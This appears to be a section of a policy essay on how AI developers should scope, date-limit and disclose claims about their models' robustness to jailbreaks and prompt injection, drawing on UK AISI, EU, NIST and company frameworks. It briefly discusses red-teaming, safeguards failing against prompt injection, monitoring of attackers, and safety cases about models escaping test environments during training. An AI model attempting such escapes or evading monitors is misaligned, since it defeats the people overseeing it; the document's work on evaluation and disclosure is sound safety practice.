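A claim about the current system should be withdrawn once an attack within its scope succeeds. It should also be withdrawn when the developer replaces the model, until tests of the new model support it again. Smaller changes are harder to judge. For example, few people would have guessed that Anthropic's classifiers for hacking requests would make its browser agent more vulnerable to prompt injection. Testers should therefore rerun the whole fixed set after every change, and bring back human attackers after a large change or an unexpected result.

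Events outside the company can also make a result out of date. In 2024 UK AISI listed developments that might call for new evaluations, including new software for building agents and newly discovered ways around safeguards. A developer could use the same list to decide when to review its own claims. If a new class of attack breaks a competitor's model, a claim of resistance to "known attacks" is out of date even if the product hasn't changed.

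Companies already accept the principle of repeated testing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that their safety policies specify when and how often models must be evaluated, for example during training and before and after release. Repeated testing is needed because new capabilities and risks can appear as companies develop and deploy models, as the UK government noted in 2023.

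A fixed deadline is still a useful backstop. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI will reconsider its model reports at least every six months under the EU's rules, and revise them after further training or a riskier integration. Revising after such changes is more important than the deadline, because six months alone would be too slow. Anthropic released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within five months.

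### What official guidance and safety cases add

Most official guidance is about process more than statistics. UK AISI treats testing safeguards as a separate problem from testing what a model can do. Its *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* proposes five principles that form a step-by-step plan, and it has released a template for developers who want to follow them. Kaur's template would fit inside such a plan as the record of each test.

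Companies can use the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets the code, and also covers a Californian law. OpenAI commits to documenting why a model's most serious risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that justification. This commitment works like an expiry clause and is the part of the framework most worth copying in robustness claims, though it will help customers only if they can read the conditions.

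The framework also treats a one-time test of a model's dangerous abilities as a lower bound on those abilities, because better tools and techniques may bring out more. The same reasoning applies to testing safeguards, since a better red team usually finds more attacks that work. OpenAI says it has treated models as over a capability threshold because it couldn't rule that out, and developers should be equally cautious about robustness.

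In 2024, the US standards agency NIST drafted guidance on the misuse of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. In response, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) noted that a developer's test results may not apply to a product that another company builds on the model. It wanted NIST's AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) to advise developers on how to communicate this uncertainty. Developers should therefore state whether a robustness claim covers only their own product, and a company that adds a new tool to the model needs to run its own test. CDT also wanted red teams to include subject experts, know the common ways around safeguards and work in realistic conditions.

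A safety case goes further than any of these documents because it has to connect the evidence to a decision. Suppose a developer argues that its agent is safe enough to sell because casual attackers rarely succeed, monitoring will catch anyone who makes hundreds of attempts, and staff can block an attacker within an hour. The red-team result supports only the part about casual attackers. The developer needs separate evidence for the monitoring and the response time, and if either fails, the whole argument may fail. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives an example of such an argument for protections against misuse.

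OpenAI is moving toward structured safety documentation. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to have such documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes protections for research, internal use and public release. EconoTimes reports that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each new stage, and that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its standards.

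These safety cases mainly concern what a model might do during training, such as escaping from its test environment, so they don't by themselves support a claim about jailbreaks. But OpenAI's wording is a good example of how to scope a claim. OpenAI says that teams of its own models try to break out of its isolated computing environments, without claiming that a breakout is impossible.

Kaur suggests a check for any safety case. Each source of evidence can shift a reader's belief by only a limited amount, so an argument is unsound if it expresses more confidence than all its sources together could justify. Nobody has yet worked out how to apply this check to arguments that mix numbers with expert judgement, and Kaur isn't confident that it can work on real ones.

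### What to publish and what to keep back

Developers have good reasons to withhold some of this information. Anyone can copy a published attack. Other developers can train on a published test set, which makes a good score weaker evidence of robustness. UK AISI's predecessor kept the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation (techUK, 2024) and limited what it published about proprietary or security-sensitive matters. Companies also don't want to show competitors how their safeguards work.

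These reasons hardly apply to most parts of a claim. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning that a test had 129 scenarios, that the testers spent 600 hours or that the upper bound was 2.3%. A competitor gains little more, so commercial secrecy is a weak excuse for a developer to withhold its denominators.

Failures that haven't been fixed are the hardest to report. If a company announces that its agent is weakest when it reads attached files, some attackers will target that feature. But capable attackers may find the weakness anyway, and customers who don't know about it can't switch the feature off. A reasonable compromise is to publish the number and severity of open failures immediately, describe the affected feature when there is a fix or a deadline passes, and never publish the working attack text. The deadline is essential because a company could otherwise avoid disclosing a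 problem by never fixing it. Customers should hear about the problem sooner if they can protect themselves by turning something off.

Outside assessors should also be able to read the full log, including what the public can't see, and say publicly whether the summary is fair. This would be a stronger check than OpenAI's procedure, in which employees can propose that the company disclose a safety incident and disagreements go to its Safety Advisory Group. That procedure is better than none, but it leaves the decision with the company.

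Giving a respected tester access to a system doesn't certify that the system is robust. UK AISI said from the start that it didn't intend its evaluations to label systems "safe" or "unsafe". A developer who writes "tested by UK AISI" should add what the institute attacked, for how long and what it found. If the institute or the developer can't publish one of those facts, the developer should say that it is missing.
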